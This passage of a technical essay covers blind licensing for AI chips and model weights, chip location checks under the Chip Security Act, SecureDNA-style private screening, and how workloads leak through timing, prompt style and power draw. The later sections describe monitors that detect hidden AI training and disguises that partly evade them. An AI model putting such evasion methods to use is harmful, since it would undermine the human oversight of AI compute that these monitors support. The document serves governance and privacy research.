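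They would differ from those in Petrie's main design, though, which checks an elliptic-curve signature called ECDSA. Cryptographers have published blind forms of ECDSA, but they are more complicated than blind RSA, and the Privacy Pass standard includes none of them. Petrie allows for other public-key methods, so the block could check RSA signatures instead. Checking one takes only a few multiplications if the public exponent $e$ is small, but the numbers are eight times as long as those on a 256-bit curve, so the block would probably be larger or slower.

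In 2024 Petrie expected hardware versions of offline licensing to take two to four years. A chip that reached customers in 2029 and ran for five years would go out of use just before 2035, when NIST intends to disallow RSA. In case the cryptography is broken, Petrie would mix several kinds of block on each chip. Some would share a secret AES key with the authority (AES is a standard cipher with no public key). Others would use no cryptography. Each of these would store 10,000 secret bits, and a licence would have to contain the 50 that the block's random number selected. After a hundred monthly licences, an attacker who had kept them all would know half the bits and need about $2^{25}$ guesses to forge another, which would take roughly a year at one guess a second.

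Neither kind of backup can be blind, because the authority has to look up each block's secrets. If a chip needed licences for even one such block, the authority could identify the chip. A blind scheme could therefore use only public-key blocks, and would lose protection that Petrie considers important against attackers with unknown abilities.

Blind signing also requires a separate signature for every block. With a thousand blocks on each of 20,000 chips and one licence per chip a day, the authority would sign 20 million numbers a day, and about 5 gigabytes would travel in each direction. Hashing all of a chip's numbers together would reduce this to one signature per chip, with a short proof for each block that its number was included. But the authority couldn't see how many numbers had been hashed together, so an owner could combine the numbers from a hundred chips and use up only one licence.

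In return, blinding would address a worry about espionage. Petrie acknowledges that sending out some 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers could alarm operators who deliberately keep their data centres off the internet, since a compromised chip could hide stolen data in the numbers. If the owner's computer does the blinding, the data that leaves the building contains no information about the chip's numbers. The authority can't hide instructions in its reply either, because in this form of RSA each hash has only one valid signature, which the owner's computer has already checked. A company might want blind licensing for this reason even if it didn't mind the authority knowing which chips it used.

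### What the authority would still know

The authority would know how many licences each applicant had obtained and when. In the example above, it would know that a company was running about 20,000 chips, but not which chips they were or where they were located.

Much of that loss comes from the random numbers, not the blinding. Petrie's firmware licence names the chip, but the licence in the main embedded design does not. Blinding prevents an inspector who finds a licence file on a seized machine from looking up who requested it. If the authority signed the random numbers openly, it would still keep a list of them that made this lookup possible.

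| Can the authority… | Licence names the chip | Licence for a random number | Blind licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit an applicant's total use? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| stop all chips by ending licensing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| refuse one particular chip? | Yes | No | No |
| trace a licence on a seized machine? | Yes | Yes | No |
| find out where a chip is? | No | No | No |

The limit on total use still holds because each block keeps its own count. However an owner distributes its licences, its chips can't do more work than the licences allow in total. But an owner could save up allowance while licences were easy to get and keep computing after the authority stopped issuing them. The authority couldn't ask for proof of use, as it does in the firmware design, without identifying the chips, so each block would need a built-in maximum on the allowance it can hold, perhaps a few days' work.

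Thieves and smugglers would still need someone to request licences for them. An approved company could do this by passing on numbers from a thousand chips abroad and switching off a thousand of its own, and the authority would see the same total as before. The company would lose some of its own computing, which is some deterrent, but a determined buyer could compensate it for the loss.

A blind authority could recover some information about which chips it licenses by using several signing keys. Petrie suggests a different key for each batch of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can't license every chip. The authority would then also know which batch each request was for. If one batch had gone only to Malaysia, the authority would have reason to question a request under that batch's key from a company that had never bought chips there. Smaller batches would give the authority more information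 but reduce privacy, and a batch of one would identify the chip, just as a licence that names it would.

### Finding smuggled chips

Current American policy focuses mainly on where chips are. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be much higher or lower, because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that investigators have found. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that smuggling was happening.

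Congress's main answer is the Chip Security Act. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on December 8, includes the Act and two other bills on exports to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Act was not yet law on December 9, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days.

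The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Huizenga offered in June, gives the fullest account of how the act would work. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips sold abroad, one that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Regular inspections, formal assurances from a trusted company, or electronic location checks could all count. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. A blind licence satisfies none of this, because it would show only that an approved applicant had vouched for a number, and a smuggled chip can produce a number as easily as any other chip.

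Electronic checks work by timing a reply. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and gets the answer after a time $t$, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d=\frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore could not hear from it in less than about 25 milliseconds. The answer is useful only if the server knows which chip sent it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore recommends combining these checks with a central register of chips. It judges that software alone could do the timing, fairly cheaply and soon.

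Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studied the options with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and inventory software, and found that only timed replies and physical inspections were secure and accurate enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. CSET recommends timed replies supported by a few inspections. The inspections would have to be unpredictable. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to move chips before the inspectors arrived.

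In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, has since told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

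The other objection applies more to licences than to location checks. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off-switch creates a single point of failure that enemies could exploit, and compares it to the Clipper Chip, a failed American scheme from the 1990s that gave the government access to encrypted messages. Blind signing would prevent the authority from singling out one chip or data centre, but the authority could still cut off a company, and anyone who destroyed the authority's signing keys would eventually stop every chip. Petrie proposes keeping backups of the keys in several places, issuing licences that last for days in case communications fail, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could sign.

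The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply from a group that supports the bill, claims that the act forbids kill switches. Huizenga's text says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, which is not a ban. It also calls for a later study of ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips and tells the department to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality. This might conceivably lead to offline licences, though only for exported chips, since the act does not cover chips in the United States. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would directly require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. A check would have to confirm the licence before the chip could connect.

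If a government used both location checks and blind licensing, the location checks would reveal which chips a company had and where they were, and the licensing would reveal how much the company was computing in total. The blinding would then hide little more than how the company divided its work among its own chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips could use privacy-preserving cryptography to confirm to an authority that nobody had tampered with them, but an authority looking for smuggled chips would still want to know which chip had sent each confirmation.

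Blind licences would make more sense in an international agreement to limit total computing. Petrie mentions that the countries in such an agreement could act as licensing authorities. They might accept a count of each other's licences more readily than a map of each other's data centres, but they would still need inspectors to check that nobody was making or hoarding chips without security blocks.

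## Setting conditions on requests the issuer cannot read

An issuer that cannot read a request can still refuse it based on the applicant's name, nationality or number of earlier requests. *Blind and Threshold Blind Signatures* (Abraham, Stern and Tomescu, 2026) points out that a blind signer gives up only its view of the message and keeps full control over whether to sign. To enforce a rule about the request itself, such as a ban on one class of model, the issuer needs the licensee to reveal the part the rule concerns or prove that the hidden part obeys the rule.

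### Showing part of the request

A partially oblivious PRF adds a public tag that both sides see, while $x$ stays hidden. Tyagi, Celi and colleagues, in *A Fast and Simple Partially Oblivious PRF, with Applications*, designed the version that the specification by Davidson and colleagues uses:

$$F_k(\text{tag},x)=H\big(x,\ \text{tag},\ H'(x)^{1/(k+h(\text{tag}))}\big).$$

The extra hash function $h$ turns the tag into a number. The exchange works as before, except that the issuer raises the blinded request to the power $1/(k+h(\text{tag}))$ instead of $k$.

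In the small group modulo 23, let $k=7$, $H'(x)=3$ and $r=5$, so the licensee again sends 13. Suppose the tag is "March", which $h$ maps to 3. The issuer computes the inverse of $7+3=10$ modulo 11, which is also 10, and returns $13^{10}\equiv 16$. The licensee removes the blinding by computing $16^9\equiv 8$. If the tag were "April", which $h$ maps to 8, the issuer would use the inverse of $15\equiv 4$, which is 3, and the licensee would get 4.

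A licensee cannot turn the March value into the April one, because that would require raising 8 to the power $(k+3)/(k+8)$ and the licensee doesn't know $k$. Tyagi and colleagues count answers separately for each tag, so three answers for March give at most three March keys and no help with April. Their proof relies on a new assumption, which they justify the same way as the one behind the plain OPRF.

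The issuer could get the same separation with a new secret every month, but Tyagi and colleagues point out that licensees would then have to keep checking that they all held the same new public key. With tags, one published key $y=g^k$ is enough, because the licensee can compute any tag's key as $y\,g^{h(\text{tag})}$. For March that is $8\times 4^3\equiv 6$, and the issuer proves that it used the matching exponent. The licensee's software should still refuse unusual tags, because an issuer that labelled one company's request "March, series 4471" could recognise the token as easily as if it had used a separate key for that company.

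Tags add about 25% to the computing time of a plain OPRF. In tests by Tyagi and colleagues, the issuer needed about a third of a millisecond per request, compared with four milliseconds for an older design that used pairings.

A licensing authority might use tags like these:

| Tag | Rule it enforces | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Month | Tokens expire, so nobody can save them up | When the licensee obtained the token |
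| Licence class | A licence for a small translation model cannot open a more capable one | Which class the licensee asked for |
| Compute band | A token for 100 hours cannot pay for 10,000 | The rough size of the job |

The class tag fixes a weakness of the oblivious key servers described earlier, where a licence for one file could open any other file under the same secret. The developer encrypts each model with the key for its class. A licensee that asks for a top-class model under a lower tag gets an answer, but the resulting key doesn't open the file.

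Month tags suit tokens better than files, since a developer would have to re-encrypt each file every month. Tags also make it harder to replace the authority's secret. The earlier scheme updated every stored file with a single factor, but Tyagi and colleagues note that their function would need a different factor for each tag.

Checking a tagged OPRF token still requires the key $k$. For hosts and chips that must not hold $k$, the authority could use a partially blind signature, such as the one Mao and colleagues proposed for chatbots, and put the same tags in the signature's visible part.

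### What a tag costs in anonymity

Suppose each of an authority's 12 licensees obtains one token a month. When a licensee spends a token without giving its name, anyone with the issuer's log has a one in twelve chance of guessing the owner. The 12 licensees are the token's anonymity set.

Suppose the token carries a class tag, and only three licensees asked for the top class that month. The chance of correctly guessing whose top-class token it is rises to one in three. If the tag also gives the country, and two of the three licensees are American and one is Japanese, the Japanese company's token identifies it.

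More generally, let the tags sort $n$ licensees with one token each into $m$ groups of sizes $s_1,\dots,s_m$. A random token comes from group $i$ with probability $s_i/n$, and a guess within that group is right with probability $1/s_i$. The overall chance of a right guess is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{s_i}=\frac{m}{n}.$$

Three classes give a chance of $3/12$, or one in four. Splitting each class into two countries raises the chance to one in two. An authority with three classes, four compute bands and five countries would have 60 possible tags for its 12 licensees, and each licensee could easily be alone in its group.

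Unequal use makes this worse. If one of the three top-class licensees obtains 33,600 tokens for a large training run and the other two obtain 100 each, one of their tokens chosen at random has a 99.4% chance of belonging to the first.

Tyagi and colleagues think some loss of privacy is probably unavoidable if an issuer wants to restrict how people use tokens. A website with millions of visitors can accept the loss, but an authority that licensed only frontier developers might never have more than a few dozen applicants. It could merge its classes, use quarters instead of months, or wait until five licensees had asked for a tag before issuing any tokens under it. Waiting would protect them all, but could delay a company that needed an unusual licence quickly.

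When a company requests a key to encrypted weights, the authority already knows who is asking, so the tag instead narrows down which file the key is for. If the top class contains four models, the authority has a one-in-four chance of guessing which one the company opened, or better if it knows something about the company's business.

### Proving that a hidden request obeys a rule

Zero-knowledge proofs can enforce a rule without revealing a tag. The licensee first commits to its request $x$ by sending $\mathrm{Hash}(x,\rho)$, where $\rho$ is a long random number that stops the issuer from testing guesses of $x$. The licensee can't change $x$ after that, and it then proves that the committed $x$ meets the rule. If $x$ is a model's hash, the rule might require it to be on a public list of approved models. If $x$ includes a planned amount of computing, the rule might cap that amount.

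The licensee must also prove that its blinded request contains the same $x$, or it could commit to an approved model and request the key to another. To do this, it proves that it knows the blinding factor $r$ that turns the approved model's $H'(x)$ into the request, which is 13 in the small-group example. Proving only that such an $r$ exists would not be enough, because one exists for every possible input. In a large group, a licensee that blinded a forbidden model knows $r$ only for that model and would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find the $r$ for an approved one. Anyone who could do that could also compute $k$ from the issuer's public key and derive keys without the issuer.

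In *Pivot* (2026), an isogeny-based OPRF that several servers run together, the client proves that it made its request by blinding the hash of some input. Without this proof, the client could send any curve it liked and have the servers apply their secret to it. The proof covers only the form of the request, so a licensing authority would have to add its own rules about the content. Cryptographers have also designed blind signatures in which the signer sets a condition on the hidden message and the user proves that the message meets it.

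The closest working example for a key server is Kaminow's *Opal*, a University of Maryland project. It uses the example of a doctor who stores encrypted patient files and normally opens three a day. A daily limit prevents a thief who steals the doctor's password from opening them all. An ordinary key server could enforce the limit with a counter, but it would then learn which files the doctor opened and when. Opal keeps the counters with the user instead.

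The user sorts files into groups and holds a list of how many it has opened from each, for example 3 from A, 4 from B and 8 from C, with a random serial number. The server has signed a hash of this list without seeing the numbers. To open another file from group A, the user does the following:

1. It raises the counter for A from 3 to 4, picks a new serial number and hashes the new list.
2. It sends the server the old serial number, the new hash and a blinded request for the file's key.
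3. It proves that the server signed the old list, that the new list differs by one permitted step, that all counters are within their limits and that the blinded request has the right form.
4. The server checks the proof and refuses any serial number it has seen before. It then answers the request and signs the new hash.

The old serial number works like a nullifier, since a user who reused an earlier list with lower counters would have to reveal its serial number twice. The server never learns the counters, the group or the file.

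Opal hides whether the user is opening an old file or encrypting a new one. Both kinds of request contain a fresh random number. For a new file, the user proves that this number is part of the input used to compute the key, so the request cannot reproduce an old key and doesn't need to count towards the limit. A request to open an old file includes a fresh number only so that it looks the same as a request to encrypt a new one.

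Kaminow built a version that allowed five requests in total, two groups and three files per group, and restored one request each day. Making a proof took about 7.7 seconds and checking it took 0.44 seconds. This delay is small for model weights. One server could check almost 200,000 requests a day, probably far more than an authority would receive for frontier models. Chip licences would be harder, because the earlier example of 20 million signatures a day would need about 100 such servers to check proofs and about 1,800 machines to make them, unless one proof covered many requests.

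For licensing, the groups could be licence classes. The authority would sign a starting list with a limit for each class. A licensee could then open a top-class model without revealing that it had used its top-class allowance. This avoids the loss of anonymity that a class tag causes. The authority would have to give each licensee only one starting list, because a second would double the licensee's limits.

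An authority should not copy Opal's blinding, though. Kaminow chooses $r$ from only $2^{64}$ values, far fewer than a group of $2^{256}$ elements allows, so a request is no longer consistent with every possible input. An issuer that guessed $x$ could test the guess in roughly $2^{32}$ steps, which would take hours on an ordinary computer. Opal's input also contains a user secret that the server would have to guess, but users would not have this protection if a key server's inputs were the public fingerprints of known models.

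### What the licensee declares and what it runs

A proof that a request is within a cap shows only that the licensee wrote down a number below the cap. Suppose the cap is $10^{25}$ operations and a company commits to a plan for $10^{24}$. The proof is valid, so the authority issues the licence. If the company then trains for ten times as long as it said, the proof is still valid, because it concerned only the plan.

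Encrypted weights are a partial exception. A key for an approved file decrypts only that file, so the licensee gains nothing by lying about $x$. But a dishonest developer could encrypt a different model under an approved fingerprint, and a licensee could decrypt the approved model and then retrain it.

Attestation can link the declaration to what the machine runs. The licensee gives $x$ and $\rho$ to approved software inside a trusted execution environment. The software checks them against the commitment, hashes the weights it has loaded and does not run them if the hash differs from $x$. It could then send the authority a signed statement that the hash matched, without revealing the hash. For compute requests, the chip's own meter would have to stop the job at the declared amount. Both methods depend on the security of the hardware's signing key.

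### Screening DNA orders without reading them

Approved lists and caps are public, but an authority may also want to check requests against a list that it cannot publish. For example, companies that make DNA to order want to know whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Customers don't want to reveal their designs, which may be trade secrets, and publishing a complete list of newly discovered threats would be dangerous. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that compares orders with the list without revealing the customers' designs or the list.

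The DNA company's software cuts an order into every overlapping fragment of fixed length, starting at 30 letters, along with the short protein sequences that the DNA encodes. It gets the OPRF output for each fragment from a group of key servers that share a secret $k$, in the threshold arrangement described earlier. It then sends the outputs to a database of the OPRF outputs of known hazards. The database checks for matches and replies that the order is accepted, needs attention or is denied.

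An ordinary hash would be too weak here, because a determined attacker could hash enough of the $4^{30}$ (about $10^{18}$) possible 30-letter fragments to reconstruct much of the list or the order. With an OPRF, the attacker needs the key servers for every guess, and the servers can limit how many guesses they answer. According to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), the key servers and the database each count how many sequences a DNA company has submitted in the past 24 hours. The SecureDNA team told the researchers that it relies mainly on further monitoring to catch abuse. The analysis also found a weakness in how the system's computers authenticated one another, which a later version fixed.

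The database still learns the length of an order and, if there is a match, which entry on the list matched. It may also detect that two customers' orders share a fragment, because the same fragment always gives the same output under the same key.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA, totaling 67 million letters, that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. The system denied 0.41% of the genes, and every denied gene closely resembled the hazard it had matched. It flagged none of the orders for storing data in DNA, which make good controls because they have no biological purpose. A prototype that cost about \$8,000 a year could screen ten billion letters annually, and a typical check finished faster than most web pages load. Baum and colleagues estimated that \$50,000 of server hardware would cover the world's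 DNA synthesis for the next five years.

That first version assumed that the key servers followed the protocol. Baum, Berlips and colleagues, in *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, added a check that catches servers that don't. The client adds one extra value to its batch, chosen so that all the values multiply to a number whose $k$th power it already knows. In the small group, the client can compute $16^7\equiv 18$ without knowing that $k=7$, because $16=g^2$, so $16^7=y^2=8^2$. If its two real values are 3 and 9, it adds 4, since $3\times 9\times 4\equiv 16$. Honest servers return 2, 4 and 8, which multiply to $64\equiv 18$. A wrong answer would almost certainly change the product, and blinding hides which value is extra. The check added less than 5% to the computing time, and SecureDNA now uses it. An authority that issued keys in large batches could use the same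 check.

### Exemptions for approved laboratories

Some laboratories need dangerous DNA for legitimate work, such as developing a vaccine. A researcher picks the organisms or sequences from a menu, and the institution's biosafety officer approves the request by signing an exemption token. The officer's authority comes from a chain of certificates that runs from the SecureDNA Foundation through a national biosafety body. The researcher submits the order with the token and a code from a security device that costs \$20 to \$30. A laboratory can pass on part of its exemption to a member but can't add to the exemption.

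This resembles a licence for restricted models, with a local officer who knows the applicant and a central system that checks the officer's signature. But the exemption is not blind. Sherman and colleagues show that the database receives the token, which lists the exempted sequences, and Baum and colleagues describe automatic notices to the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers. Only customers who handle the most dangerous material give up some privacy. An AI authority could likewise require visible requests for a few models and keep requests for the rest blind.

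### One changed weight

A similar system could find exact copies of models that an authority had banned or that someone had stolen. A cloud provider would hash the weights a customer had uploaded, obtain the OPRF output for that hash and look for a match in a database. The authority would not learn what the customer was running unless it matched, and the provider would not learn what else was in the database.

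A hash check would fail as soon as the customer changed the file. Altering a single weight gives the model a completely different hash but leaves its answers practically the same. For a selection of hazards, SecureDNA handles small changes by listing every one-letter variant in its database in advance. A DNA fragment of 42 letters has only 126 such variants, because each letter has three alternatives. The same list for a model with seven billion 16-bit weights would need about $4.6\times 10^{14}$ entries, because each weight has 65,535 alternatives. Even that list would cover only changes to one weight, and a customer can change any number of them.

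The provider could instead hash the model in fragments of perhaps a thousand weights, so that most fragments would still match if a customer altered a few weights. But a short program could remove every match in seconds by making one small change in each of the seven million fragments. Further training would probably do the same by accident. Dangerous DNA is harder to disguise because many changes destroy its function, and SecureDNA tries to predict the ones that don't. Neural networks tolerate small errors throughout, as the image classifiers that Song and colleagues tested did.

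A list of approved models has the opposite problem. The authority refuses a disguised copy of a banned model because the copy isn't on the list, but it also refuses every harmless update to an approved model. A company that retrained its model each week would need 52 approvals a year. That may be acceptable for a few frontier models, but not for the very large number of small variants that developers share.

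SecureDNA also depends on an honest party that can read the order. That party is the DNA company, which sees the whole sequence and wants to avoid making anything dangerous. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a company can skip the screening unless its machines enforce it. For rented chips, a cloud provider might be the honest party. A company that trains on its own chips would be in the position of both the customer and the DNA company, so the check would have to run in protected hardware that the company couldn't bypass.

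The method might suit training data better than weights, because a copied passage of text can be recognised from any few dozen words of it. A provider could check a dataset for passages from a secret list of dangerous documents without showing the dataset to anyone. SecureDNA's client processes about 1,100 letters a second per processor core. If each word counts as one letter, ten thousand cores could process a trillion words in about a day. The system would need many more key servers than SecureDNA has, and a developer could still evade the check by paraphrasing the documents before training.

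SecureDNA's database also signs a dated receipt that records the number of fragments screened and the version of the list used. A provider could keep such receipts to show that it had checked a customer's data, without keeping the data. Baum and colleagues suggest storing the outputs as well, so that trusted parties could release old keys after a catastrophe and search past orders for a hazard that was unknown when the orders were placed.

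## What reveals the workload even when issuance is blind

Even if an authority learns nothing from a request, the job that follows leaves records elsewhere. Suppose a drug company wants to retrain a model on 300 rented accelerators for a week, which takes 50,400 accelerator-hours, or 504 of the 100-hour tokens described earlier. It gets the tokens in March and takes them to a cloud provider in April.

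| Stage | What the authority sees | What the provider sees | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Company name, 504 tokens, date | Nothing | Network carrier: the company contacted the authority |
| Payment | Nothing | Amount, and usually the payer | Bank: payer, provider and amount |
| Spending | Provider and time, if it keeps the list of spent tokens | 504 tokens at once, and a network address | Network carrier: time and size of the upload |
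| Run | Nothing | Chips, duration, power draw, and the content unless something protects it | Electricity supplier: the building's consumption |
| Completion | Nothing | Size of the finished model | Network carrier: time and size of the download |

The company could hide its name and network address from the provider by paying through an intermediary and connecting through a relay. But the number 504 would still appear in both the authority's and the provider's records, and they could match the two if no other licensee had obtained that many tokens. A cautious company would ask for a round number, say 1,000 every quarter, and keep the tokens it didn't need.

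### Timing

The IETF's architecture document for Privacy Pass (2024) warns that timing can link a token to its request. The risk is greatest for tokens that a licensee builds around a host's challenge. The licensee can request one only after the challenge arrives, and presumably spends it soon afterwards, so the only candidates are the licensees who made requests in between. If other licensees' requests arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance that none arrives during a time $t$ is

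$$e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Timing is not a concern for a web service with a million requests a day, but it can identify licensees when an authority receives only 20. The chance of an hour without any other request is then 43%, and a token requested and spent in that hour has only one possible owner. Tokens are much harder to trace if licensees can save them for weeks, although hosts then need a shared list of spent tokens.

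Deposits have the same weakness. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's ZK API credits, one reader pointed out that paying into the contract is a public transaction, often from an address that an exchange has tied to a verified customer. If a developer deposits \$100 and a new anonymous user appears within minutes, an observer can easily guess that the user is the developer.

### What refunds and delays describe

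The former Hugging Face engineer who said the refunds were open to cheating also raised a privacy problem. A refund of 80 cents from a one-dollar maximum means the answer cost 20 cents, which indicates how long the prompt and answer were. The host can also measure the delay before the first word, which depends on the prompt's length and on whether the server has recently processed the same opening. Some hosts speed up a large model by using a small one to draft words for it to check, and the share of drafted words that it accepts varies with the subject. A host could group requests with similar measurements and attribute them to one user, even though each request carries a fresh nullifier.

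The engineer had not tested this on real users, but cited a documented flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models. Response times revealed whether two requests began with the same text, even when they shared only eight words or word fragments. The test scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The developers have since patched the flaw.

A host that can read the prompts learns little more from these measurements. The measurements matter when protected hardware hides the text, because lengths and delays remain visible from outside.

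Flat prices would hide the refund, but they would also raise costs. The engineer put the extra cost at 20–40%. Another participant put it at about 100 times, because OpenRouter required a budget of more than \$5 for requests that cost about a cent on average. The lower estimate might hold for short, predictable answers, but the higher one seems closer for agents, whose reasoning may run anywhere from a hundred words to a hundred thousand.

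A second version of the credits replaced the user's collection of refunds with one encrypted running total, which the host updated and signed after each request. This version had a simpler leak. The engineer noticed that the user sent the same encrypted total back with the next request, so the host could recognise it. A short simulation recovered each user's entire chain of requests. Crapis then added a step that disguises the total before each use.

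### Recognising the author of a prompt

Pham and colleagues tested whether a host could recognise its former customers from their prompts alone. They collected about 172,500 real conversations from 25,357 users of a general chat service and nearly 4,000 from 146 users of coding agents, mostly Claude Code. They removed usernames, file paths, web addresses and project names from the coding conversations.

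They sorted each collection by date and treated the last quarter as anonymous, as if everyone had switched to an anonymous service on the same day. The attacker had some or all of the earlier conversations, labeled with their authors' names. An embedding model converted each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that conversations with similar meanings had similar lists. In the simplest attack, the attacker attributed each anonymous conversation to the author of the named conversation with the closest list.

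Some people in the last quarter had no earlier history, so the attacker also had to decide when to name nobody. Researchers call this an open-set test, and it needs two measures:

- The identification rate is the share of known users for whom the attacker correctly names the author of at least one anonymous conversation.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown users for whom the attacker wrongly matches at least one conversation to a known person.

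An attacker who accepts weaker matches identifies more users but also makes more false acceptances. With false acceptances held to 10%, the attacks identified about 50–75% of the coding users when the known conversations were recent, compared with at most 5% for random guessing. For general chat, they identified up to about 10% of users, compared with 1% for guessing.

The coding result comes from only about 30 known users, so one person more or less changes it by over three percentage points, and the true rate for similar developers could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The chat result comes from roughly 500 to 1,500 known users, but a chat match is weak evidence by itself. With 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown users, the attacker would correctly identify about 100 of the known users and wrongly name about 100 of the unknown ones.

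A licensed company probably resembles the coding users more, since it returns to the same projects week after week. It would also be easier to identify. If an authority has a dozen licensees and their names are public, the attacker can largely ignore everyone else.

Pham and colleagues tried rewriting the prompts with a tool that changes writing style, with the Open Anonymity Project's own scrubber, and with a new method that adds text to mislead the embedding model. None of these substantially lowered the identification rate. A harsher method, which replaced words one at a time, made more than half of the coding conversations unusable, according to a language model that graded them, and the attack still identified 40–50% of the users.

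This is partly because identifying a user takes only one conversation. If each conversation has a 5% chance of revealing its author, a user with 20 conversations has a 64% chance of being identified at least once. A defence that halves the risk per conversation only lowers that chance to 40%. Even without names, the attacker could sort anonymous conversations by author much better than chance, though far from perfectly.

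One participant in the ZK API discussion defended anonymous credits by arguing that if a host links 80% of a person's requests, the other 20% stay anonymous. That helps someone who asks about both restaurants and politics, but it helps a company with one secret less, because the secret may appear in the first conversation the host links.

### Scale and power

The size of a large training run may be enough to identify its developer. The earlier example of 20,000 chips running for a week used 33,600 tokens. If only four of an authority's 12 licensees could afford such a run, its size rules out the other eight. If only one of those four has ever obtained 33,600 tokens, the authority can identify the developer from its log.

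Smaller tokens would not help, because the provider sees them all arrive for one job. Splitting the job between providers would help more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that each provider's records cover only its own machines. But training needs fast connections between chips, so a developer can't easily spread one run across several providers.

Large users of hosted models also stand out. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (Liao, 2025) cites a study of real traffic in which 29 customers, 1.2% of the total, sent 90% of the requests.

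Power draw can reveal a training run to someone who can't see the provider's records. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model each accelerator as drawing up to about 1.1 kilowatts, so 20,000 of them would draw up to about 22 megawatts. During training, power draw also dips about once a second, when the chips finish a burst of calculation and exchange results. Their program tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated data centres, with a meter taking two readings a second for the whole building, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and falsely flagged 1% of ordinary workloads. Other jobs with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

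Only one of the eight disguises tested, extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle, defeated the program. It hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

Measurements on a real chip support this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, answering prompts and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. For three of the four, a classifier trained on the other disguises detected the training at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small training updates into ordinary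 answers, and detection fell to 48–88% until the researchers added a rule for spotting the updates.

The chip's own sensors reveal much of this without a probe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to classify 152 workloads, 59 of which were disguised training. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, accuracy averaged 98.2% but fell to 42.6% on the hardest disguise. None of these methods identifies the training data, but a competitor who also knew the size of a job would learn a good deal from them.

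### Hiding the work from the operator

Trusted execution environments can hide the content of a job from the company that runs the machine. Hosted models are harder to protect than rented chips because both the customer's text and the host's weights must stay secret. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a protected virtual machine controlled by the customer turns the text into numbers and handles every step that doesn't need the weights. The host's ordinary graphics chips do the multiplications by the weights, but on disguised numbers.

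Let $E$ be the customer's numbers and $W$ the weights. The protected machine first sends the host a fixed set of numbers $B$ and gets back $BW$. For each step it picks a fresh secret $P$, sends $E+PB$, and removes the disguise from the answer:

$$(E+PB)W-P(BW)=EW.$$

Suppose $E=(3,1)$, the weights are 5 and 6, and $B=(1,2)$. The host has already returned $1\times5+2\times6=17$. If $P=4$, the protected machine sends $(3,1)+(4,8)=(7,9)$. The host returns $7\times5+9\times6=89$, and the machine subtracts $4\times17=68$ to get 21, which is $3\times5+1\times6$.

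The disguise doesn't change the model's output. Reconstruction attacks recovered more than 97.5% of the text without the disguise and an average of 1.34% with it.

The host can still learn something about the customer's data. It knows $B$, so in the example it can double the first number it received and subtract the second, which gives $2\times7-9=5$. That equals $2\times3-1$, because the disguise cancels. In a real model, $B$ has fewer rows than the customer's data has columns, so some combinations of the data are always left undisguised. The 1.34% therefore shows that the tested attacks failed, but an attack that used those combinations might do better. The weights have a similar problem. In the example, the protected machine could solve for the weights 5 and 6 from the results 17 and 21. Huang and colleagues propose that the host approve the software in the protected machine and block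 anything that could be used to recover the weights.

They also assume that the host follows the protocol, and they exclude physical attacks and leaks through timing.

### Hiding the traffic

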